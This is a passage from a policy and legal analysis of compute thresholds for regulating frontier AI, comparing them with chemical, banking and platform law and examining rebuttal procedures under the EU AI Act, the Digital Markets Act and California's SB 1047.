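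In Amazon's case, the judges would overturn the legislature's choice only if it was "manifestly inappropriate", a test that King and Van Standen (2025), in *Amazon v Commission*, call a very high threshold for companies to meet. The ruling therefore establishes that a size threshold can be lawful without an individual assessment, but not that it is the fairest rule available. MetLife had the advantage of challenging an agency's decision about one company, whereas Amazon challenged a general rule written by legislators.

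Scholars disagree about how far the ruling separates platform law from banking law. Palumbo, in *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, reads it as a break with the financial meaning of systemic risk, which people had also used to interpret the AI Act. Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, accepts that platforms need not be interconnected but argues that the two regimes still work alike, because both impose extra duties on the largest companies before any harm occurs. Both are largely right, since Palumbo is writing about the definition of the risk and Stanescu about the method of supervision. It is mainly the method of supervision that matters for the comparison with compute thresholds.

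Tar reported in February that Amazon has appealed the ruling (*Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, 2026). The Commission has also appealed, although it won. It argues that the judges should not have let Amazon use this case to attack certain parts of the law, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). If the Commission succeeds, companies will find it harder to bring such challenges.

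The fashion retailer Zalando sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, and the Digital Services Act covers only the other sellers' listings. Zalando had more than 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 30 million counted toward the Act's size threshold. The General Court rejected its challenge in September 2025, holding that the Commission could assume all of the users had seen other sellers' listings because Zalando could not tell which ones had. An AI developer with poor records of its training runs might face a similar assumption.

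### Which of these training compute resembles

The tonnes of chemicals at a plant, a bank's assets and a platform's user numbers indicate how bad an accident could be, but not how likely it is. Size is a reasonable basis for deciding who must take precautions. A careful chlorine plant could still have a terrible leak if it stopped being careful, and its legal duties exist to keep it careful, so the owner cannot fairly object that the law ignores the plant's good behaviour.

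Training compute also indicates how much harm could occur, but less directly than a quantity of chlorine or dynamite does. A regulator who relies on it may be wrong about what the model can do. A developer can therefore complain that the law has misjudged the model, rather than that it has disregarded the company's precautions. The operator of a chlorine plant does not have that complaint.

Of the three measures, bank assets seem closest to compute, because the same total can conceal very different contents. A bank with $200 billion in short-term government bonds is in a different position from one with $200 billion in risky property loans. The same is true of compute, as the large video generators show. Chemical law handles this better by giving each substance or hazard category its own threshold. For example, the European Union sets tiers at 5 and 20 tonnes for the most acutely toxic category.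 President Biden's executive order similarly set a separate threshold for biological models, but the state laws do not.

Compute has less in common with user numbers. Bommasani and colleagues mention users as another possible basis for a threshold. A user threshold would suit harms that grow with a model's audience, such as bad medical advice, but would work poorly for dangers that don't depend on audience size, since a thief who wants to build a weapon needs only one copy of a model.

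The measures also differ in how a company can leave the regime.

| What the law measures | Can a company leave by shrinking? | Can it leave by proving there is no danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes of a substance (Seveso III) | Yes, by holding less | Only if legislators exclude the substance for everyone |
| Bank assets (Dodd-Frank) | Yes | No |
| Monthly users (Digital Services Act) | Yes, after a year below the threshold | No |
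| Training compute (EU AI Act) | Not for a model it has already trained | Yes, exceptionally |
| Training compute (state laws) | No, but the heavier duties end if revenue falls to $500 million or less | No |

A plant can sell chlorine and a bank can sell loans to get below a size threshold, but a developer cannot reduce the compute already used to train a model. The state laws therefore offer neither of the usual ways out of the lighter duties. Because a developer can do nothing to change its own position, it is more important for legislators to update the threshold.

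### Regulating developers as entities

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as companies, instead of using their models to decide which developers the law covers. Their sample wording would apply to a developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI.

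Ball and Ramakrishnan compare banks with drug companies. A pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank starts to manage its risks badly, so regulators supervise the bank itself. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because a model's safety depends on what its developer keeps doing to monitor and protect it.

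Some of the risks do not come from any one model. A spy might steal the design of a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety-check systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. A threshold applied to each model separately could miss the combination, much as a chemical rule without the adding-up formula would miss the site with chlorine and bromine.

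Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect compute to become harder to define. Legislators could decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run crashes and the developer restarts it from an earlier point. They could also decide whether all use of a model counts as training if the model keeps learning during use, and whether the law should cover a small model because a large model produced its more efficient design. But different states might decide differently, and developers would have a reason to arrange their training around the rules.

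A spending threshold avoids these puzzles and spares regulators from deciding when a modified model counts as a new one, because a company could report at regular intervals. Courts already know how to treat related companies as one if a developer tries to avoid the threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan give more weight to the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to developers that spend much less. They think society would still need special rules for the leading companies, but admit they have no very good answer for the rest.

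Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo of the Institute for Law & AI (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, prefer a trigger based on compute, combined with other measures, to one based on the developer. They argue that the special problems of these models come from the models themselves, and that their developers vary considerably. On reasoning models, they reply that a model with more training compute still tends to do better than one with less when both have the same time to work on a question.

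Whether it is fairer to base a threshold on the company or the model depends on the duty. It makes sense to use features of the company to decide who must vet staff or guard research secrets, but features of the model are a better guide to which models need testing for a dangerous ability. A spending threshold is still open to the complaint that the law penalises developers for being large, because it makes size the explicit test. It also favours an efficient developer over a wasteful one even if their models are equally dangerous.

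Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss hybrids, such as a law covering companies that have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and spend above a certain amount. Less than three months later, California adopted a similar test in SB 53, with revenue in place of spending. The law's heavier duties cover both the models and company practices such as security.

### Whether ability to pay is a fairer ground

Revenue tests reflect the common idea that it is fair for those who can better afford a burden to carry more of it. A duty that costs $5 million a year takes 10 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 million, 1 per cent at $500 million and 0.025 per cent at $20 billion. The cost would hardly affect the largest company, but the smallest might have to dismiss staff to comply.

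But ability to pay cannot explain why a company should have to take precautions at all. A rich company with a harmless product has nothing to guard against, and Posner's "Well, so what?" about the size of Cyanamid applies here. Low revenue doesn't make a model safer, either. A haulage firm that cannot afford brakes should not run lorries, even if it is a start-up. A developer with $450 million in revenue and a dangerous model avoids California's heavier duties, and the public bears the extra risk.

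When the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, it said that the most serious risks often occur on very large platforms and that those platforms can absorb the extra cost. Risk and money coincide fairly well for platforms, because an audience of 45 million tends to bring both. This may be less true in AI as training gets cheaper, because a company with modest sales will be able to build a model that only a very large company could once afford.

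Ability to pay justifies some duties better than others. Much of the information that developers publish helps officials, researchers and rival companies understand the technology. This information is a public good, like a weather service, and governments often ask richer people to pay more for public goods. It therefore seems fair to ask rich developers to publish more, even if their models are no more dangerous than a small rival's. Ability to pay is a weaker reason for requiring developers to secure their models against theft, because the company that creates that risk has to control it.

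Legislators can also decide separately who must take precautions and who pays for supervision. The Digital Services Act bases its duties on user numbers but caps each provider's supervisory fee at 0.05 per cent of its worldwide annual net income. Seveso III requires safety reports regardless of revenue. A family firm with 25 tonnes of chlorine must write one just as a multinational must, because the chlorine would be equally dangerous to the neighbours. An AI law could likewise require the same essential precautions from every developer of a dangerous model and use public money, or fees from the largest companies, to help smaller developers pay for them.

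## How a presumption is rebutted under the EU AI Act and the Digital Markets Act

Amazon told the General Court that the EU could have let platforms contest a presumption, as the Digital Markets Act does, instead of setting their duties by size alone. The AI Act takes roughly that approach. Its Article 52 lets a provider contest the presumption that applies above 10^25 FLOP. Key phrases in Article 52 also appear in the Digital Markets Act, which companies have been invoking since 2023, so rebuttals under that law give some idea of how rebuttals under the AI Act might go.

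### Notifying the Commission

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the threshold, or once it becomes known that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) state that developers should estimate the total computing power before the main training run begins, because they plan it well before they train a model. A developer that expects to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has to notify the Commission before the model exists. One that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep monitoring its total, because later training might take it over.

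The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer arrived at it. Any rebuttal goes in the same filing, since Article 52 of the AI Act allows a provider to present its arguments "with its notification". The developer therefore has two weeks to prepare its case, unless it started earlier.

A company that modifies someone else's model can end up in the same position, but this should be rare. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP of additional training.

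Article 52 of the AI Act requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risk because of "its specific characteristics". The last phrase means that a developer has to rely on features of its own model and cannot rebut the presumption by arguing that 10^25 is too low a threshold for everyone.

The word "exceptionally" is more awkward. It implies that most models above the threshold will keep the classification, which made sense when only a few models were that large. The law presumes that models above the threshold are among the most advanced, but if 100 models exceed it, they can't all be. If 80 of them are well behind, the Commission must either accept 80 exceptions or keep classifying models on the basis of a capability they don't have.

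### What counts as evidence

A developer can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities, or that the model has them but, for some other reason, presents no systemic risk. The first argument seems much more likely to succeed. The European Commission expects developers to include what they know about the model's capabilities, including its scores on standard tests. If the model is not finished, they can forecast its scores from the results of smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe anything else that might affect capability, such as the model's design, its number of parameters, how they selected the training data, what tools the model will use and how much text it can take in at once.

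The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, and says it does not treat high-impact capabilities as a fixed level. It also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a developer whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in training starts with a better case than one whose model used 9 × 10^25, even if both must produce the same kind of evidence.

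A developer cannot rebut the AI Act's presumption by pointing to its safety measures. The European Commission takes the view that even a model shown to refuse every request for help with a cyberattack still poses systemic risks, which the developer has to keep assessing and mitigating. The refusals can help the developer comply with Article 55, but they cannot exempt it from the article's obligations.

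This makes sense for safeguards that someone could remove, since the model could still help with the attack. It is harder to apply to a developer that leaves dangerous material out of the training data. A model that never learned much virology is less capable in that field, and the Commission lists data selection among the factors that affect capability. But if the model matched the leading models at everything else, the developer would probably still fail to rebut the presumption, because the presumption concerns how advanced the model is overall.

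Developers seem to have very little scope left to make the second argument, that a model has high-impact capabilities but no systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk partly by a model's reach, so a developer could perhaps argue that it will supply a very capable model to only three hospitals. The Commission could reply that restricting access is a safety measure, and that the hospitals' copies could be stolen or the developer could find more customers. Neither the guidelines nor the FAQ gives an example of a model for which the argument would succeed.

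The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that disagrees about safety measures would probably have to go to court.

### The decision and the wait for it

If the Commission intends to reject the developer's arguments, it must send the developer a draft decision, let the developer respond, and give the developer access to the file, subject to confidentiality. The final decision must include reasons. These rights come from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 52 does not set a deadline for the decision.

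The time the Commission takes to decide matters because filing a rebuttal does not suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the developer has owed the systemic-risk duties since its model crossed the threshold. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end only when it informs the developer. For example, if a model crosses the threshold on 1 March and the Commission informs the developer on 1 September that it accepts the rebuttal, the developer has had six months of duties for a model that should not have been in the category.

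A developer can reduce this burden by filing early. If it notifies the Commission before training and gets an answer before the model's compute passes 10^25 FLOP, the duties may never apply to it. But an early filing has to rely on forecasts, and the Commission may be reluctant to accept a forecast that an unfinished model will be mediocre.

A developer that rebuts the presumption under the AI Act must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the decision rested on seriously incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later using the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act.

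Reassessment of a designation is a separate procedure from rebuttal. Under Article 52(5), a provider whose model the Commission has designated on the Annex XIII criteria can ask for a reassessment after six months. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

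Article 52, as the European Commission publishes it, contains no equivalent for a model that the compute presumption put in the category. Article 52(5) gives developers an express right to request a reassessment only if the Commission designated the model. This gap is strange, because a model that was among the best in the world when its developer notified the Commission may be ordinary three years later. The Commission could still raise the threshold for everyone, and nothing in Article 52 forbids it from reconsidering a single model.

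### What Regulation 2026/1755 adds

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets detailed rules of procedure under the AI Act for the Commission's evaluations of general-purpose models and for cases that may lead to a fine. It does not list rebuttals under Article 52.

In a case that could lead to a fine, the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. It can see the documents mentioned in those findings, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the rest of the file without redactions, apart from material such as the Commission's internal documents. The Commission must impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each step in its investigation restarts the five years, but the total cannot normally exceed ten.

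To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access to its weights and source code, and can require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. Outside evaluators must be independent of the developer, and the developer can object if they are not. An evaluation would be a good way to check a developer's claim that its model is unremarkable, but the Regulation doesn't give developers the right to demand one.

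Developers who file a rebuttal get a little extra time. The Regulation's rule on counting time applies to deadlines throughout the AI Act, so a developer that learns on a Friday that it will cross the threshold has two weeks from the next working day, normally Monday. It probably cannot get an extension, because the Regulation allows extensions only of time limits that the Commission sets, and the Act sets the two-week limit.

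If a developer conceals a large model and the Commission moves to fine it, the Regulation guarantees the developer three weeks to reply. A developer that reports its model promptly and argues that the presumption is wrong has a right to be heard before a rejection, but the Regulation guarantees it no particular amount of time. This difference is slightly perverse, although a fine is more serious and the Commission may well give both developers the same time in practice.

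### Whether anyone has tried

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a developer trying to rebut the compute presumption. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on rebuttals, and a successful developer might prefer not to announce that it had persuaded the EU its model was unexceptional. Article 52 does require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but no such list seems to be public yet.

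The Commission evidently has some idea of which models count as having systemic risk. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an article by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU.

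The Commission largely has to take developers' word for how much compute they used. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports on an open letter in which three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify compute and test results itself. Until it can, a dishonest developer might find it easier to understate its compute than to rebut the presumption, though it would risk a fine for failing to notify.

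### The presumption in the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. Under Article 3(1), a gatekeeper has a significant impact on the EU's internal market, runs a service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach users, and has an entrenched and durable position or will foreseeably have one soon. Article 3(2) presumes that a company meets these conditions if

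- it had annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and provides the same service in at least three member states;
- the service had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year;
- the service reached both of those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

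Under Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act, a company can present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, "exceptionally", it does not meet the conditions in Article 3(1) even though it meets the Act's numerical thresholds. The Commission can reject arguments that do not "manifestly call into question" the presumption. If the arguments do call the presumption into question, the Commission can open a market investigation before deciding.

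In its AI guidelines, the Commission says, in almost the same words as the Digital Markets Act, that it will look for arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption of high-impact capabilities. Article 52 of the AI Act does not use the word "manifestly". Under the Digital Markets Act, the phrase determines whether the Commission examines a company's case further. The AI Act has no second stage, so meeting the standard might be enough to rebut the presumption. But Article 52 requires the developer to "demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risk, which sounds harder than calling the presumption into question. A developer with a borderline case cannot be sure which standard the Commission will apply.

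The two procedures also differ in their timing.

| | AI Act | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notify and file arguments | Two weeks | Two months |
| Time for the Commission to decide | No limit in Article 52 | 45 working days, plus a target of five months if it investigates |
| Duties while the company waits | Yes, once the model has crossed the threshold | No; they begin within six months of designation |
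| Later review | No express right for a model classified by compute | On request if the facts change substantially, and at least every three years |

Some of this difference is defensible. A company that wrongly escapes the Digital Markets Act for six months may harm its competitors, whereas a dangerous model could do irreversible damage in that time. That is a reason to keep the duties in force while a developer waits for a decision, but it does not explain why a developer should get two weeks when a platform gets two months.

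### ByteDance v Commission

ByteDance, the Chinese company that then ran TikTok worldwide, was the first to test the standard in court. The Commission designated it as a gatekeeper in September 2023. Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling*, a law firm's commentary, explains that ByteDance was the only gatekeeper that did not meet the turnover test and qualified through its market value instead. (An account on Verfassungsblog (2024), a site for legal scholars, has it meeting the turnover test too, but that is hard to square with ByteDance's own argument that its EU turnover was low.)

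ByteDance argued that its market value came mainly from China and was therefore weak evidence of its importance in Europe. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven*, the company also argued that it had no "ecosystem", meaning a family of linked services through which it could use its data and power, and that many TikTok users also used rival social networks. It presented TikTok as a newcomer challenging Meta and Google.

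The company sued in the General Court of the European Union in November 2023 and asked for its duties to be suspended in the meantime. The court refused in February 2024 but agreed to hear the case quickly. The *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024) dismissed the challenge that July.

The judges held that a company must show, with a high degree of plausibility, that the presumption is open to question, and that ByteDance had not done so. ByteDance's market value and TikTok's user numbers had risen in each of the last three financial years and far exceeded the thresholds, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Bytedance's action dismissed by the CJEU*. The judges accepted that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but it had since grown to about half the size of Facebook or Instagram in the EU, even after Meta and Google launched their own short-video services.

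ByteDance also complained of unequal treatment, because the Commission had accepted other companies' rebuttals. Noerr's *TikTok remains accountable under the Digital Markets Act (DMA)* reports that the judges required a company relying on earlier decisions to explain why its situation is comparable, especially if those decisions concerned a different type of service. An AI developer relying on a rival's successful rebuttal would presumably have to explain this too, which will be difficult if the Commission does not publish its decisions.

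ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. The Grand Chamber, a panel of 15 judges for important cases, heard the appeal on 12 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *TikTok asks Europe's top court to scrap its gatekeeper status* (2026). ByteDance argued that it only had to call its gatekeeper status into question, not disprove it, according to MLex's *ByteDance argues EU court wrongly assessed its rebuttal of tech gatekeeper status*. If that reading is right, AI developers could cite it against the Commission, which borrowed the phrase "call into question" for its guidelines.

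### Services that escaped designation

Other companies have had much more success rebutting the presumption. Between September 2023 and February 2026, the Commission accepted that at least twelve services were not important gateways even though they met the thresholds.

| Service | Company | Decision | Market investigation? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | Alphabet | September 2023 | No | Email uses open standards, so businesses can reach Gmail users from any email service |
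| Outlook.com | Microsoft | September 2023 | No | As for Gmail |
| Samsung Internet Browser | Samsung | September 2023 | No | Limited use; relied on a browser engine developed mainly by Google |
| iMessage | Apple | February 2024 | Yes | Businesses made little use of it to reach customers |
| Bing | Microsoft | February 2024 | Yes | Very small next to Google Search |
| Edge | Microsoft | February 2024 | Yes | Limited use, although Windows comes with it |
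| Microsoft Advertising | Microsoft | February 2024 | Yes | Small share of online advertising |
| X Ads | X | May 2024 | No | Small share of online advertising |
| TikTok Ads | ByteDance | May 2024 | No | Small share of online advertising |
| X | X | October 2024 | Yes | Not an important way for businesses to reach users |
| Apple Ads | Apple | February 2026 | No | Very limited scale in the EU |
| Apple Maps | Apple | February 2026 | No | Relatively low use in the EU |

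These twelve successes compare with one clear failure, TikTok's social network. The resulting 92 per cent success rate is unreliable because companies are most likely to file a rebuttal when they have a good case. Nobody filed a serious one for Google Search, for example. Failures are also harder to count, because companies often mix rebuttals with other arguments. Apple argued that Safari was three browsers, only one of which met the thresholds. The Commission disagreed, but that dispute was about the basic fact, so it doesn't count as a failed rebuttal.

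All five market investigations ended in the company's favour, so the decisive step seems to have been persuading the Commission to open one. This suggests that "manifestly call into question" is a demanding test, even when meeting it only leads to an investigation.

Most of the services for which companies rebutted the presumption had many users but were small compared with the market leader. Even Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the world, succeeded for four of its services. This is encouraging for AI developers below the top rank, because the AI Act's presumption also concerns how a model compares with the leaders. The developer of a model that clearly trails the leaders on every standard test is in a similar position to Microsoft with Bing.

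Google's rebuttal for Gmail succeeded for a different reason. Gmail was very widely used, but that did not give Google the kind of control the Digital Markets Act was written to address. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a model that was as capable as the leading models but posed no systemic risk, and the guidelines make that case hard to argue.

### A weather model and a protein model

A developer that trained a model on weather data with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold, would probably not need to rebut the presumption. It applies only to *general-purpose* models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

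As a rough test, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. One of its examples of a model outside the category is a weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which can do none of these things and performs only a narrow set of tasks. Using 30 times as much compute would not make such a model more general, so its developer would still have no need to notify the Commission or rebut a presumption.

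A model that designs proteins is a harder case because it does produce a kind of text, strings of letters that each stand for an amino acid. But the Commission chose language as a criterion because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and a model that only produces amino-acid sequences can't do much of that. It is probably not general-purpose either. A model that can design a new toxin could therefore fall outside the systemic-risk rules, while a mediocre chatbot trained with the same compute would fall inside them.

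Now suppose the developer spends 80 per cent of the compute on proteins and 20 per cent on ordinary English text, so that scientists can discuss the designs with the model. The text accounts for 6 × 10^24 FLOP, 60 times the amount in the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model. If the model can only talk about proteins, the developer can still argue that it is too narrow to be general-purpose, just as the Commission excludes a model that can only transcribe speech. If the model can also write essays, translate and program, it is probably general-purpose.

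In that case the presumption applies, because the law counts all 3 × 10^25 FLOP, not just the part spent on text. The developer would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of realising it would cross the threshold, probably before training. Its best argument would be that the compute figure is misleading, since the 6 × 10^24 FLOP spent on text is less than a tenth of what xAI used for Grok-3 in early 2025. It could support this with forecasts showing that the model would be far behind the leading models in reasoning, programming and general knowledge.

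The Commission might accept that the model is bad at programming but point out that it is the best in the world at designing proteins. The Act does not make clear whether a model has to match the most advanced models in every area or only in one important area. The Commission would have good reason to prefer the second reading here, because a model that is excellent at designing proteins and can explain its designs in plain English might be more dangerous than a better all-round chatbot.

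The developer could not answer this by promising that the model will refuse to design toxins, because refusal is a safety measure. It could say that it left toxins out of the training data and show that the model designs them badly, which would at least be evidence about capability. Even if that persuaded the Commission, the developer would have to notify the Commission again before substantially retraining the model on toxin data.

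## Whether a right of rebuttal answers the fairness objection

A right of rebuttal looks like a complete answer to the complaint that compute thresholds burden the developers of harmless models. If a developer can prove that its model does not belong in the regulated category, the law never has to hold anyone to a false presumption. But this works only under four conditions:

1. It is possible to disprove the presumed fact.
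2. The developer can get the evidence in time to avoid the duties.
3. The attempt costs little compared with the duties it would remove.
4. Whoever decides has no stake in the answer.

If any of these conditions fails, some developers will keep duties that they owe only because the law is mistaken about their models.

### Who should have to produce the evidence

The usual reason for putting the burden on developers is that they have the evidence. They know what data went into the model, they hold its weights and they can test it whenever they like. Officials would have to ask for all this and then work out what it meant.

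Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, ask which side in a lawsuit should have to produce evidence if the aim is to keep costs down. In their model, the side with the burden loses if nobody produces anything. That side therefore goes to the expense of presenting the evidence only when the evidence is favourable, and the other side never needs to present anything.

Applied to AI, this means that officials with the burden would pay to prove their case only for dangerous models, and developers with the burden would pay only for harmless ones. Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, O the officials' cost of proving danger and D the developer's cost of proving harmlessness. It is cheaper to put the burden on officials if

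p × O < (1 − p) × D

Suppose it would cost officials $20 million to prove that a model is dangerous and a developer only $1 million to prove that it is harmless. That sounds like an easy case for putting the burden on the developer. But if one model in 40 is dangerous, the expected cost per model is $500,000 with the burden on officials and $975,000 with the burden on developers. The developer's burden is cheaper only if more than about one model in 21 is dangerous. (The figures are illustrative.)

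The argument that the presumption is fair because developers can rebut it with cheap tests is weaker than it sounds if most models above a threshold are harmless. In the EU, it will weaken further as more ordinary models cross 10^25 FLOP and more developers have to pay to rebut the presumption.

The formula does not account for mistakes, because Hay and Spier assume that the evidence reveals the truth and that both sides know what it shows. In a separate Indiana Law Journal article, Hay adds uncertainty about the merits of a claim, which seems essential for AI. Evidence about a new model may be inconclusive, in which case the side with the burden of proof loses, whatever the truth is. Developers of dangerous models may therefore avoid safety duties when officials have the burden, and developers of harmless models may remain subject to them when the burden is theirs. Someone who fears a catastrophe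 will reasonably prefer to risk some unnecessary safety work, even if this costs more on average.

Uncertainty also affects what officials can infer from a developer's silence. If a defendant could easily show the court an undisputed videotape and doesn't, the tape probably hurts the defendant's case. But a developer that files no rebuttal may have decided that complying would cost less than arguing.

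Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, assigns the burden of proof with a different aim, to influence how people behave before any dispute. When the dispute is about one side's conduct, Sanchirico finds that the incentive is strongest if the other side has the burden of proof. This is a reason to make officials prove that a developer broke the rules before penalising it. The finding has less bearing on disputes about a model's capabilities, since the law is not trying to stop developers from building capable models.

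### What would count as disproof

No developer can rebut a presumption that a general-purpose model is risky as decisively as a missing person can rebut a presumption of death by walking into court. Tests show only how the model behaved under test conditions, and after its release somebody may find a better way to prompt it, connect it to new tools or train it further.

*Politicians can't change math* (2024), an essay against California's SB 1047, argues that nobody can give an assurance that a released model won't cause harm, because other people can change it. This is right about models whose weights are public, but developers that keep their weights private have much more control. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, illustrates how little further training is needed to change a model. According to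 leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI has said that its models begin to behave differently after further training on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee puts at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of GPT-4's training data. That change in behaviour may be enough to stop a model from refusing to help, though it doesn't give the model a new ability to design weapons.

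The law therefore has to accept something less than proof that a model is harmless. The EU does this by presuming a capability, which developers can dispute with test scores. But the link between that capability and danger is unclear. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that "systemic risk" in the AI Act is a placeholder for what nobody yet knows about these models rather than a measurable danger. The standard for high-impact capabilities moves with the best models, and the threshold does not specify which harms developers should prevent. Companies help fill this gap by contributing to a code of practice. Carey expects them to favour risks that are easy to measure, and points out that one draft of the code moved risks to fundamental rights from the list developers had to consider to a list they could choose to consider.

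If Carey is right, it is hard to say what a developer would have to disprove, because uncertainty about a model can be removed only by learning more about it. A developer that tested its model exhaustively and found that it could help build a biological weapon would have removed much of the uncertainty, while the developer of a harmless but poorly understood model would not. That would be a bad reason to release the first developer from its duties. Uncertainty is a good reason to require an investigation, but the developer's duties afterwards should depend on what the investigation finds.

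Carey goes too far in saying that the threshold provides no certainty, because a developer can calculate in advance whether it will exceed 10^25 FLOP. Developers can also answer the Commission's question about how a model compares with the leading ones. They can therefore disprove the European presumption, but only because it is about a model's rank. A model well behind the leaders might escape the category even if it could help with a serious cyberattack.

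An imperfect test of danger might still be good enough for a rebuttal. Suppose there are 40 models, one of which will cause $1 billion of damage if its developer takes no precautions. The duties cost $5 million per model and reduce the chance of that damage by 20 per cent. A $1 million test clears 90 per cent of harmless models, but has a 20 per cent chance of clearing the dangerous one. If every developer takes the test, about 35 harmless models leave the category, which saves about $176 million. The tests cost $40 million, and the risk of clearing the dangerous model adds $40 million in expected damage (0.2 × 0.2 × $1 billion), so allowing rebuttal is clearly worthwhile. If the dangerous model would instead cause $100 billion of damage, the added expected damage rises to $4 billion. It would then be much better to keep all 40 models in the category, which makes rebuttal hardest to justify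 for the disasters that worry legislators most.

### California's limited duty exemption

Early versions of SB 1047 let developers avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying that a model was safe. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarises the version of 20 March 2024, which required a developer to determine before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". If it couldn't, it could still train the model, but only with safeguards such as strong cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. In April, senators renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional.

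Under the April text, California Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. A hazardous capability was one that would make it significantly easier to cause, for example, mass casualties with a biological weapon or $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for changes that other people might make to the model later. It could claim the exemption at two points:

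- Before training, it could show that the model would score lower on every relevant benchmark, and be no more capable in general, than a model that already had an exemption or a model outside the bill that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities.
- After training, it could test the model itself.

In both cases, the developer had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury. No official had to approve it.

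The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", arguing that a developer could not know whether its model was safe without training it, and could not train it without knowing. This was a misreading, because a developer that did not claim the exemption could train the model with the safeguards in place and test it afterwards. But a developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards from the start did face a difficulty, because it had to predict what its model would be able to do.

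The bill made that prediction easier for developers who were behind. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, suggests that a company spending $100 million on compute in 2026 could have claimed the exemption because someone else would already have trained a bigger model. Under the April text, though, this would have worked only if the bigger model was also exempt. The first developer to reach a given level would have had to pay for the testing, and if its model passed, everyone behind it could have relied on the result. That seems a sensible way to share the cost of testing.

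Honest mistakes were a more serious problem. *Q and A on proposed SB 1047*, a guide to the bill, said that developers would have 30 days to report a good-faith mistake. But under the bill's text, the 30 days ran from the end of training, so a developer that discovered a dangerous ability a year later would have missed the deadline. It might still have had a defence, because the bill withdrew protection only if the exemption was "unreasonable", meaning that it overlooked a foreseeable risk or a weakness in testing. A risk counted as foreseeable if a standards body or another developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release. The other developer did not need to have published its finding, so a company could have lost its exemption over a risk known only to a rival.

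Amendments of 5 June relaxed the standard for the exemption, so that a developer only had to "provide reasonable assurance" that its model was not hazardous, and limited the bill to models whose compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. The Assembly's privacy committee then abolished the exemption, and LegiScan's *CA SB1047* records its vote on 18 June and the amended text on 20 June. *Politicians can’t change math*, dated 28 June, still attacked the old requirement.

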